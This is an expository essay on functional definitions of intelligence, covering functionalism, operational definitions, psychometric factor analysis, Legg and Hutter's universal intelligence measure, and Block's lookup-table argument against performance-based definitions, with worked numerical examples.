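# Functional definitions of intelligence and their extension to emotional and social intelligence

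## What it means to define intelligence by its function

Under a functional definition, a thing is intelligent to the degree that it performs some specified function well, regardless of what it is made of or what happens inside it. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers without error. A chess program finds a strong move in almost any position. A nurse notices that a patient is joking because he is frightened, sits down, and words the bad news so that he can take it in. All three do something well, which raises the question of whether "intelligent" applies to them in the same sense.

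A single functional definition can cover emotional and social intelligence along with the intellectual kind, because its form doesn't limit which function it names. A calculator does very well if the function is arithmetic, as does a nurse if the function is handling other people's fear.

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions, and those by psychologists differ on whether intelligence includes emotional and social skills. Cyril Burt took intelligence to be a quality that is "intellectual and not emotional or moral", which excludes a nurse's tact. Howard Gardner, who proposed the theory of multiple intelligences, described an intelligence as the ability to solve problems or create products that some culture values, which includes it. A few definitions in the list specify a mechanism. J. Peterson's, for example, makes intelligence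 a biological mechanism, which excludes a calculator whatever it can do. Most of the definitions by AI researchers are functional in form, such as Marvin Minsky's, which defines intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems.

### Three ideas that share a name

Two related ideas have names similar to "functional definition." Functionalism is a philosophical theory about what mental states are. An operational definition identifies a concept with the procedure for measuring it. A person can accept any one of the three ideas and reject the others.

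In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) propose judging intelligence strictly by a system's responses, as in black-box testing, where a tester feeds inputs to a product and checks the outputs without seeing how it works. This is meant to stop people from dismissing a good performance because the system does not think like a human. A system is skilled at chess, for instance, if it chooses a move that will probably lead to victory, whatever the position, more often than some chosen percentage of the time. Sritriratanarak and Garcia hold that intelligence also requires learning, knowledge and reasoning, so they call chess engines and language models partially intelligent. People who agree to ignore the mechanism may therefore still disagree about which functions count as intelligence.

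Functionalism answers a different question, which is what makes a mental state a pain or a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* contrasts mousetraps with diamonds. A diamond must be a carbon crystal with a certain lattice, so an equally hard and clear stone of another composition is not a diamond. A mousetrap is anything that catches or kills mice, whether by spring, glue or poison. Functionalists hold that mental states, like mousetraps, are defined by what they do. In a simplified example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In humans, a certain kind of nerve activity may play this role. If something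 else played it in a Martian with a silicon brain, the Martian would be in pain too. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for the idea that different materials can perform the same function.

This resembles the functional definition applied to pain, but it includes clauses about belief, desire and anxiety, which are inner states. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, illustrates the point with a drinks machine. In one state the machine needs the full price, and in another it needs only half. A nickel moves it from the first state to the second, so a complete description of either state must mention the other. An observer who recorded only that a nickel sometimes yields a drink and sometimes yields nothing would miss the states. Functionalists therefore disagree with the behaviourists, who tried to define mental states by outward behaviour and dispositions to behave. Hilary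 Putnam, the philosopher who did most to launch functionalism in the 1960s, imagined people who feel pain but have lost every disposition to show it. Block adds the opposite case of perfect pretenders, who act as if they are in pain but feel none. In both cases, whether someone is in pain depends on what goes on inside them.

The two positions are therefore independent. Someone may believe that pains and beliefs are states of living brains, which no machine could have, and still call the chess program intelligent at chess, since that judgement concerns only its moves. A functionalist may refuse to call the program intelligent. If intelligence resembles belief, it requires the right inner organisation, and two systems that give the same answers might be organised differently. So despite the similar names, functionalists about the mind have a reason to examine a system's inner workings.

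The operational definition of intelligence dates to 1923, when the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test." Boring meant this as a starting point, though critics often quote it as an absurdity. He called the definition narrow, regretted that psychologists had not chosen a more technical word, and expected later observation to extend it. The general doctrine came in 1927, when the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that a concept such as length means nothing more than the operations physicists use to measure it. Psychologists, including Boring, adopted this doctrine under the name of operationism.

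Boring's remark can pass for a functional definition with "doing well on intelligence tests" in the blank, but it makes the test the definition of intelligence, whereas a functional definition treats a test as evidence of what people can do. Boring mentions competent army surgeons who had scored low. By his definition they had little intelligence, and their skill was a special ability that they had probably acquired late. A functional definition with "performing surgery" in the blank ranks the same men high, and the army's test is then a poor guide to what they can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) points out that if the method of measurement defines the concept, the method is automatically valid, and nobody can sensibly ask whether it measures the right thing. Average IQ scores have risen from one generation to the next, and many researchers doubt that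 people have become that much cleverer. Anyone who takes Boring's sentence as the full meaning of "intelligence" cannot state this doubt.

### Why leave the mechanism out

The main reason to define intelligence by its function is to allow comparison. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, wants the word to mean the same thing when someone ranks two AI agents as when someone ranks two people, because otherwise it would name two different concepts. Definitions built around humans don't meet this requirement. Boring's, as Chen observes, excludes cats and dogs, infants, and anyone who cannot read the questions or communicate with the examiner. Boring would not count a rat's success in a maze as a sign of intelligence until someone had shown that maze scores correlate with the common element in the tests. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, held by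 contrast that varying kinds and degrees of intelligence occur in "people, many animals and some machines".

A definition that refers to neurons cannot cover that range. Sritriratanarak and Garcia adapt a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra and say that a zoologist's definition of swimming does not help in the study of submarines. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) cites Alan Turing's earlier view that it "cannot be of theoretical importance" whether a computer works electrically or mechanically. Defining intelligence by function can also be a practical choice. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) report in *Unsocial Intelligence* that Google DeepMind's framework for grading progress toward general AI rates capabilities and ignores processes, partly because researchers understand so little of what happens inside current systems. The framework's developers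 would reconsider if that understanding improved.

Because a functional definition ignores mechanism, a system can satisfy it without helping to explain how other intelligent systems work. An aeroplane flies without flapping, and studying its engines teaches nothing about how birds stay up. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the same point about AI programs and human thought. This limits the uses of a functional definition but does not refute it, since the aeroplane does fly. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) objects that many benchmarks stand in for the ability in question, although nobody has established that they measure it. This is a serious objection to particular tests. Whether it also applies to the definition depends on whether good performance can ever be enough to count as intelligence.

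The choice between defining intelligence by outcome and defining it by process also involves value judgments. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a "thick" concept, like "health", because it both describes behaviour and evaluates it. When researchers defend an outcome-only standard as useful, readers can fairly ask who it is useful to.

To choose among definitions, Chen borrows four requirements from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought it pointless to ask whether a definition of a vague everyday word is true and better to ask whether it is satisfactory. The definition should stay close enough to ordinary usage to replace the old word in most cases, use exact terms, lead to laws and measurements, and be as simple as the other requirements allow. Chen illustrates the trade-offs by defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres. This definition is exact,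 simple and easy to test, and fails only because it is too far from what people mean by the word. A functional definition that admits any function at all could fail in the same way.

### What psychologists' tests can show

Claims about emotional and social intelligence rest largely on test scores, and a small set of statistical ideas carries most of the argument.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It runs from 1, when everyone's standing on one test matches their standing on the other exactly, through 0, when there is no linear relation, to −1, when high scores on one go with correspondingly low scores on the other. Kyllonen, in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, cites the school tests that the OECD runs across many countries, where scores in mathematics, reading, science and problem-solving correlate at .8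 to .9. Chen reports a figure of .43 between IQ tests and tests of complex problem-solving. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one score that the other accounts for, so .43 corresponds to about 18 per cent. (Boring skipped this step. He read a correlation of 60 per cent as showing a capacity made up of 60 per cent intelligence, where the squared figure would be 36.)

Scores on almost any two mental tests correlate positively. The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, g, accounts for it. Factor analysis, the method behind such claims, starts from the table of correlations among many tests and looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would produce it. Suppose a vocabulary test correlates .8 with g, a number-series test .7 and a jigsaw test .6. If g is all that connects them, the correlation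 between any two tests must equal the product of their correlations with g, which is .56 for vocabulary and number series, .48 for vocabulary and jigsaws, and .42 for number series and jigsaws. The analyst works backwards from the observed correlations between tests to each test's correlation with g. With four or more tests, there may be no set of correlations with g that reproduces all the observed ones, and then one factor is not enough. In the example, g accounts for 64, 49 and 36 per cent of the variance in the three scores. These shares are realistic, since Kyllonen gives a range of 30 to 70 per cent for the main models.

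Factor analysis alone cannot show whether g exists, because different causes can produce the same table of correlations. In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), Han van der Maas and colleagues suppose that memory, language and spatial ability help one another grow during childhood. Test scores would then correlate without a common cause, and g would resemble the Dow Jones average, which summarises share prices but does not move them. They conclude that Boring was more or less right. The dispute matters for emotional intelligence because, if g is a real common cause, adding good tests of emotional skill to an IQ battery should measure g more precisely, but if g is an index, adding them changes what g is.

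The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model is the most widely used classification of the narrower abilities. It combines the work of three psychologists and draws most heavily on John Carroll's 1993 reanalysis of 460 sets of test data. The model has three levels, with narrow abilities grouped under broad ones and g above them all. A vocabulary test, for example, measures lexical knowledge, a narrow ability that falls with other learned knowledge under the broad ability of comprehension-knowledge. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* counts about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, while *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* counts 17 broad ones. This gap gives some support to critics who, Kyllonen reports, think the model has too many abilities and too little justification for them. The model's founders also disagreed about g. According to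 *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, John Horn regarded g as a statistical abstraction, while Carroll favoured it but conceded that nobody had proved it to be an ability in its own right. Kyllonen would add emotional intelligence and collaboration to the model's abilities.

Reliability is the consistency of a test's scores. If a nurse comes top in a test of tact on Monday and near the bottom on Friday, with nothing changed in between, the test is unreliable. Unreliable tests also correlate weakly with other measures, which can make an ability look more separate from other abilities than it is.

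Validity concerns whether a test measures what its makers intend. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other measures of the same thing. For example, two tests of how well people recognise emotions in faces should rank people in much the same order. If they do not, at least one of them measures something else.

Incremental validity is how much a test improves a prediction beyond what other tests already give. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how patients will rate its nurses. A vocabulary test accounts for 10 per cent of the differences in ratings, and a tact test accounts for 12 per cent on its own. If the two together account for 13 per cent, the tact test adds only 3 points, because the other 9 overlap with what the vocabulary test already measures.

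## The parts of a functional definition and how they fit together

In a functional definition, the word "well" leaves a lot open. Suppose someone wants to turn praise for the nurse who calmed a frightened patient into a definition that an examiner could apply. The examiner needs to know six things:

- the system judged, which might be the nurse alone or the nurse together with the patient's notes and the rest of the ward
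- the function, such as telling patients bad news
- the range of conditions, which might stop at frightened adults or run on to angry ones, children and whole families
- the standard of success, such as what the patient remembers the next day, or how a senior colleague rates the talk
- the weights, which settle how much a good talk with a child counts against a good talk with an adult
- what the definition ignores, such as her training, or how sorry she really feels

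Changing any one of these parts can change who counts as more intelligent, even if nobody's behavior changes. Most published definitions specify two or three and leave the rest to the reader. In Legg and Hutter's collection, for instance, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's entry is "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". It specifies a function and a range of conditions, but no rule for comparing an agent that achieves many modest goals with one that achieves a single hard one.

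### Changing one part at a time

The system an examiner is judging is less obvious than it looks. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, imagine three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto sets out for a museum in Manhattan with no aids, takes wrong turns, and eventually gets there because the streets form a grid. Notto makes the trip with a notebook of directions and does much better. Wotto loses his phone on a hike in the woods and cannot find his way back to his car. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the navigator is the man together with his surroundings, which they call an "agent-in-context".

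Chen offers a contrasting thought experiment in which a person sits inside a robot with superhuman strength, speed and precision, and solves problems better than the same person outside it. Chen holds that the person is equally intelligent in both cases, since the same person is in control, and criticizes problem-solving definitions for ranking the person in the robot higher. But this is a fault only if the definer hasn't specified which system is being assessed. An examiner who wants to compare people can specify the person as the system and give everyone the same equipment.

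The choice of function can reverse a ranking. Barack and Jaegle compare Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Middle Palaeolithic, with George, who pushes buttons in an automated tool factory in the year 3000. George makes far better tools with far less effort, so he ranks higher if the function is producing tools, but Fred ranks higher if it is shaping an axe by hand.

The range of conditions separates a specialist from a generalist. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that if the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened. Similarly, according to the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site about AI safety, Deep Blue was better at chess, but Kasparov would have won in almost any other domain.

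A standard of success has to include a time at which to measure it, because which of two agents is better can depend on when they are compared. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every round, and another that spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, before it finds a way to earn 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36. The second catches up after 640 rounds and stays ahead from then on.

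The standard must also specify whether luck counts. In another of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks of each one, "Yes or No?" Anyone who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note a sensible player says "Yes" without thinking, and the questioner, who has planned this from the start, shoots him. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows, so they measure expected success rather than the actual outcome.

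Definitions also differ in what they ignore, and the most disputed item is resource use. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls it "efficient cross-domain optimization", which the Alignment Forum's wiki explains as hitting a small target among all possible outcomes while using few resources. François Chollet's 2019 measure also rewards efficiency, specifically in acquiring new skills. Legg and Hutter leave resource use out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not lead anyone to call it more intelligent than the human. They likewise treat emotion and consciousness as relevant only where they measurably affect performance.

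### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The weights are the hardest part to settle, which is easiest to see in a definition that specifies every part mathematically. Legg and Hutter found three features that recur across the seventy definitions they collected. Intelligence is a property of an agent interacting with its surroundings, relates to success at some goal, and depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and surroundings. They combined these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

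In Legg and Hutter's formal model, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In their example, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is $1 for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. With biased coins, it may be better to guess none or two, and a good player will notice this after a while and switch. The agent isn't told its goal and has to work it out from the rewards, as a dog does from treats.

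The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. It could describe a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
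- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over all the ways the interaction might go.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
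- Σ (sigma) means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

Legg and Hutter cap the total reward an agent can receive in any environment at 1, so that the environment itself determines how much early and late rewards matter. The usual method in machine learning is to discount later rewards by a fixed factor per round. With a factor of 0.95, an agent in effect looks about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter reject this method because, whatever the factor, some task needs a longer horizon, and because they want a single definition with no adjustable setting.

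Legg and Hutter cannot weight all environments equally, because the set of environments, E, is infinite. If each environment had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity, and if each had a weight of zero, every agent would score zero. To decide which environments should count for more, they appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. On an IQ test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the answer marked correct is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and gives 58 next. A measure that favours simple environments will, on average, reward agents that prefer simple hypotheses.

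In a simplified example with only three environments, of complexity 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the simplest environment counts four times as much as the most complex.

| Agent | Reward in the first (K = 1) | Reward in the second (K = 2) | Reward in the third (K = 3) | Score with Legg and Hutter's weights | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
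| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 |

Agents A and C each earn full reward in one environment and none in the other two. They tie under equal weights, but A scores four times as much as C under weights that favour simplicity. Under those same weights, B is only slightly ahead of A. If B earned 0.55 in each environment, it would score 0.481 and fall behind A, although it would still be far ahead under equal weights.

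In the full measure, a system that specialises in one complicated task scores close to zero. Deep Blue plays chess very well, but chess is an environment that needs a fairly long description, and Deep Blue fails in nearly all the others. A crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. Legg and Hutter regard this as the right result for a measure of general ability. They suspect that a person might not score far above some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses.

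This matters for emotional and social skill, since a frightened patient is a very complicated environment. If the shortest program describing him were only 100 bits longer than the one describing the coin game, about the space a dozen letters of text take up, his weight in the nurse's score would be smaller by a factor of 2^100, or roughly a million trillion trillion. Her skill with him would add almost nothing to her score directly. It could raise the score noticeably only if the general abilities behind it also helped her in simple games.

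### Why nobody can calculate the score

K has an exact definition, but no program can compute it for every case. Suppose someone has a 50-bit program that describes an environment. The environment's complexity is then at most 50. To show that it is exactly 50, they would have to run each of the roughly thousand trillion shorter programs and check that none produces the same description. Some of these programs will run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Finding a shorter description lowers the estimate of K, but no general procedure can establish that the estimate has reached the true value.

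Legg and Hutter accept this because they think a definition and a test serve different purposes. They draw a comparison with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, and nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. Testers check for many and accept that they may have missed one. If they defined randomness as passing their tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

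Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build the test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They avoid calculating K by generating programs at random, one bit at a time. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being generated, so simpler environments appear more often and need no separate weighting. They run the agent in each environment and average its rewards. Because some programs never stop, they discard any that needs more than 1,000 steps of computation in a round, which leaves about 90 per cent. They also replace the cap on total reward with trials of a fixed length. Making the definition usable therefore required changing both its range of conditions and its standard of success.

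Legg and Veness also had to choose a reference machine, the computer or programming language used to measure the length of programs. There is no standard one, and the choice changes how much each environment counts. Environments with shorter descriptions count for more, so a language built for handling lists favours environments made of lists, and one built for logic favours environments with logical rules. They chose a very simple language with eight symbols because it was easy to sample from. Such languages favour small abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests. Legg and Veness suggest that an elaborate reference machine could resemble the real world, so that each challenge would be about as common in the test as in life. Its designers would first have to decide what the real world is like, but the test might then give some weight to dealing with a frightened patient.

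A theorem shows that switching machines changes K by no more than the length of a translating program, which lets one universal computer imitate another. This bound is reassuring for very long descriptions, where a few bits hardly matter, but much less so for short ones, which dominate the total. In the toy example, a change of two bits would be enough to turn complexities of 1, 2 and 3 into 3, 2 and 1. Agent C would then score 0.5 and agent A 0.125. Legg and Hutter concede that the relative standing of two agents can depend on the machine. They expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents and simple machines, but admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

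Even if everyone agreed on a machine, it would still be unclear why simple environments deserve more weight. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They see no good reason to think that a simple environment or hypothesis is more likely to be true than a complex one, and point out that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature. Machine learning does have a justification for preferring simple hypotheses, but it rests on how well a learner's predictions carry over to new data and doesn't assume that the truth is simple. If Dominitz and Manski are right, Legg and Hutter's weights reflect a choice about what to reward, and agents that score well under them won't necessarily do well in the real world.

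Decision theory, the approach Dominitz and Manski prefer, can rule out some options without any weights. It first discards any action that never does better than a particular alternative and does worse in at least one possible state of the world. The same rule works for agents. An agent that earned 0.7 in all three toy environments would beat B under any positive weights. But A, B and C each do better than the others in some environment, so the rule cannot rank them. For choices like this, Dominitz and Manski say there is no single best way to proceed, only reasonable ones.

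### A formula with an inner world-model

Sritriratanarak and Garcia want to judge a system strictly by its responses. Their definition also ends in an equation, which adds up knowledge, planning and learning. The nurse can serve as the system to illustrate each term.

The knowledge term measures how closely her "world-model" matches the real world. Her world-model is her internal picture of the objects around her, what actions do and how these things relate. Closeness equals 1 when the model and the world agree completely and shrinks towards 0 as they diverge. If she thinks the patient is angry when he is frightened, her score for closeness falls.

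The planning term measures how close an agent's chosen actions bring it to its goal, and the equation divides this by the time the agent takes to choose them. Sritriratanarak and Garcia include speed because a system with unlimited time could find the best plan by trying every option.

Three further terms cover learning. They measure how much new experience improves her world-model, how much it improves her choice of actions, and how much it shortens the time she needs to choose. The last term has a minus sign because a decrease in time is an improvement.

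This arrangement has some odd consequences. Sritriratanarak and Garcia judge planning by its consistency with the system's own world-model, and count wrong predictions as a failure of knowledge. A nurse who wrongly believes that her patient is angry, and leaves him alone to cool off, can therefore get full marks for planning. Dividing by time also lets speed outweigh quality. With time in seconds and the weights at 1, a poor plan of quality 0.2 that takes a tenth of a second scores 2, while a perfect plan that takes ten seconds scores 0.1. In their discussion, they call for a weighted sum of accuracy and speed, which would avoid this.

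Sritriratanarak and Garcia also leave the weights for the user to set, whereas Legg and Hutter derive theirs from a principle, however debatable. Sritriratanarak and Garcia's main equation has six constants, and their measure of closeness has four more that set the importance of different parts of the world-model. Two users who agree on every measurement can still rank two systems in opposite orders if they choose different weights.

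A deeper problem with calling this a black-box definition is that it depends on a world-model, which is neither an input nor an output, so a black-box tester cannot observe it. Suppose two nurses say and do the same things with every patient, but one has an accurate picture of how fear works and the other has memorised a long list of rules. A test of their responses would rate them equally, but under the equation they get different marks for knowledge if their world-models differ.

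Sritriratanarak and Garcia could reply that a tester can infer the world-model from behaviour, much as an examiner infers what a student knows from the answers. Some such inference is surely possible, but behaviour doesn't always show which term is at fault. A nurse who walks out on a frightened patient may have misread him, or read him correctly and planned badly, or never had his comfort as her goal. More tests would narrow down the explanation, but the two nurses above would still pass every test alike. To keep the definition black-box, its proponents would have to say that having a certain world-model just means responding in certain ways. The two nurses would then share a world-model, and the phrase would no longer refer to anything inside them. Legg and Hutter avoid the problem because their agent is only a rule that maps histories to actions.

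Sritriratanarak and Garcia admit that they have not described how to measure the terms of the equation, and they consider this the biggest challenge their approach faces. Comparing a world-model with the real world requires knowing the real world, and any observer's knowledge of it is incomplete. A chess system might discover a link between chess and some distant branch of mathematics, and an observer who missed the link would score the system's knowledge incorrectly. The paper set out to find a definition that people could test objectively, but it concludes that an objective, absolute test of intelligence is probably impossible and that tests relative to the observer's own intelligence are probably possible.

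### Whether performance has a neutral total

Barack and Jaegle think a better formula would not fix the problem with weights. Suppose there are only two tests, weighted equally. One agent scores 1.0 on the first and 0 on the second, and another scores 0.5 on both. Anyone who believes in a single scale has to call them equally intelligent. Barack and Jaegle also discuss Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin's contrast between a Resilient Expert, who does reasonably well at moderately hard tasks in many conditions, and a Fragile Genius, who is brilliant in a few conditions and fails in the rest. In their view, the question of which is more intelligent has no answer until someone favours some conditions over others. They consider it implausible that anyone could add up performance across all contexts neutrally.

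They go further and argue that a set of tasks with fixed weights is itself one task, namely getting the highest total on that set. This applies to IQ tests, the collections of tasks that AI researchers use to compare systems, and Legg and Hutter's infinite sum. A high score shows skill at that task, and only evidence can show whether the skill carries over to others. They conclude that intelligence is "incommensurable" across agents and contexts, meaning that no measure of it is independent of a particular agent and context. They also conclude that a truly general artificial intelligence is an incoherent idea unless "general" is qualified.

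The argument shows that a total cannot be neutral. The toy example illustrates this with three environments, and Legg and Hutter's more principled weights have the same problem because they depend on the choice of reference machine. The argument's conclusion about comparison is too strong, however. An agent that does better at everything is better on any weighting. When agents have different strengths, people can still choose weights for a purpose and defend them. Decathletes can be compared even though people choose the points tables and a different table might sometimes produce a different winner. A hospital can weight conversations with children and adults by how many of each its nurses see, and so learn who is best for its own wards.

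Chen still hopes for one definition that covers humans and machines, but raises a related objection to adding up results over environments. Nobody can list every environment, so any actual test covers only a selection, which introduces a bias. Legg and Hutter could answer that their sum is a definition and that every test of it is a sample, but examiners would still have to deal with the bias in their selection.

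Chen compares six candidate definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, complex problem-solving, maximising reward, adapting to the environment, efficient learning, and prediction. Prediction does well on explanatory power and ease of testing, but does not explain how predicting something leads to acting well or benefiting from it. Chen therefore proposes the "Extended Predictive Hypothesis", in which intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions. Chen calls the second ability "gainability" and divides prediction into spontaneous and reactive kinds.

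This changes the function from achieving goals to predicting and benefiting from the predictions, which may well be easier to compare across people and machines. It still needs a standard for what counts as "benefit", and Chen's own criticism of reward-based definitions shows why that is difficult. A program plays a puzzle game for the score, while a person may give up points to enjoy the game, so the score does not measure the same success in both. The same problem arises between two people. Two nurses may both correctly foresee that a patient is about to cry and get what they want, though one stays to comfort him and the other leaves the room before he starts.

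## Whether good performance is enough for intelligence

If two nurses respond identically to every patient, but one understands fear and the other follows memorised rules, many people would say that only the first is intelligent. If they are right, good performance is evidence of intelligence but is not the same thing. Philosophers developed this objection mainly for typed conversation, because the first well-known performance test for machines was a conversation.

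### Turing's game and Ryle's soldier

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he found too vague to discuss. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

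A machine succeeds in this game by resembling a human, which is not the same as giving good answers. In Turing's sample questions, the respondent takes about thirty seconds to add two numbers and gets the sum wrong. A machine that answered instantly and correctly would reveal itself as a machine. Turing accepted that a machine might think in its own way and still lose, so he treated success in the game as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary.

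Block adds in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that human judges may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, or accept a mindless one. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. If a user typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it replied with a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

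The philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind*, published a year before Turing's paper, also ties intelligence to performance, though never to a single performance. If a soldier hits the bull's eye, we can find out whether he was skilful or lucky by asking him to shoot again in a stronger wind, from further away or at a moving target. Ryle wrote that an inquiry of this kind is into "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents", not into causes. He thought of intelligence as a disposition, like the brittleness of glass, which is a tendency to break easily rather than an event going on inside the glass.

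Ryle rejected the view that an action is intelligent because a hidden act of thinking comes before it. People can also think stupidly, so the hidden act would need another one before it to make it intelligent, and so on without end. He also distinguished intelligence from habit. Someone acting from habit repeats earlier performances, whereas someone acting intelligently adjusts each performance based on earlier ones, and so is still learning.

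On Ryle's account, an examiner could expose the nurse with the memorised rules by varying the patients until she met one her rules didn't cover. Block's objection concerns a system that has a rule for every case an examiner could present.

### Block's machine

Block begins by improving the definition that he means to refute. He removes the gullible judge and supposes, for the sake of argument, that someone can say what makes a reply "sensible" without mentioning intelligence. He also counts capacities where others had counted inclinations, so that a clever person who is paralysed, or who prefers to look stupid, still qualifies. Conversational intelligence is then the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This version escapes the cases of pretence that sink behaviourism about pain, because it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being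 intelligent. Block's argument supplies a case:

1. If the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is enough for intelligence, then everything that has the capacity is intelligent.
2. People can type only so much in an hour, and there are only so many words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
3. A large and clever team with enough time and money could therefore list every conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible.
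4. A simple machine could store the list. When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on.
5. This machine can reply sensibly to anything the interrogator types.
6. The machine is not intelligent. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster".
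7. So the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is not enough for intelligence.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. Psychologism does not require an intelligent system to work as humans do. Block imagines Martians who contribute to human journals and enjoy human films but have psychological mechanisms quite different from ours, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing answers, such as looking them all up, rule out intelligence.

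Each position in a hundred-word conversation can hold any of, say, 10,000 words, so a list of every possible string would have 10,000^100, or 10^400, entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a machine that stored one string on each atom would need the atoms of 10^320 universes. A hundred words takes only two or three minutes to type. For a full hour, Block considers an estimate of 10^1500 strings, which assumes 100 sentences with 10^15 meaningful possibilities for each.

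He suggests two ways to save space. The first is to arrange the conversations as a branching tree, which stores shared openings once and needs only one reply to each remark. If the interrogator types half of the hundred words, only those fifty create branches, so the total falls to 10^200. The second is to restrict the conversation to Basic English, a simplified form of English with 850 words. Together, the two measures leave about 10^146 branches, still far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

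### Replies to Block

An obvious objection is that a machine this large could not exist. Block answers that it only has to be possible in principle, because his opponents are making a claim about the concept of intelligence. If someone's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, pointing this out would be enough to refute it. He also doubts that the machine is physically impossible. Matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, which would let the tapes fit into something the size of a head. And a machine need not be perfect to match real people, who misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a smaller tree combined with some of Weizenbaum's tricks might be enough.

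Block's answer works well against anyone who claims to report what "intelligence" has always meant. It is weaker against someone who, like Chen following Carnap, offers a more exact replacement for a vague word. Such a definition only has to sort systems that people will actually meet, and they won't meet the one Block imagined. Block foresaw this defence and replied that nobody had given any reason to expect the definition to be fruitful. His reply shifts the dispute from logic to whether performance measures are useful, which a thought experiment can't decide.

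The argument that such a table is impossible also depends on the function being broad. A complete table for noughts and crosses would fit in a small computer file, and chess players already consult tables that cover every position with seven or fewer pieces. Sritriratanarak and Garcia accept that a table can select the best output every time without any intelligence. The argument therefore saves a purely functional definition only if the range of conditions is too wide for any table to cover.

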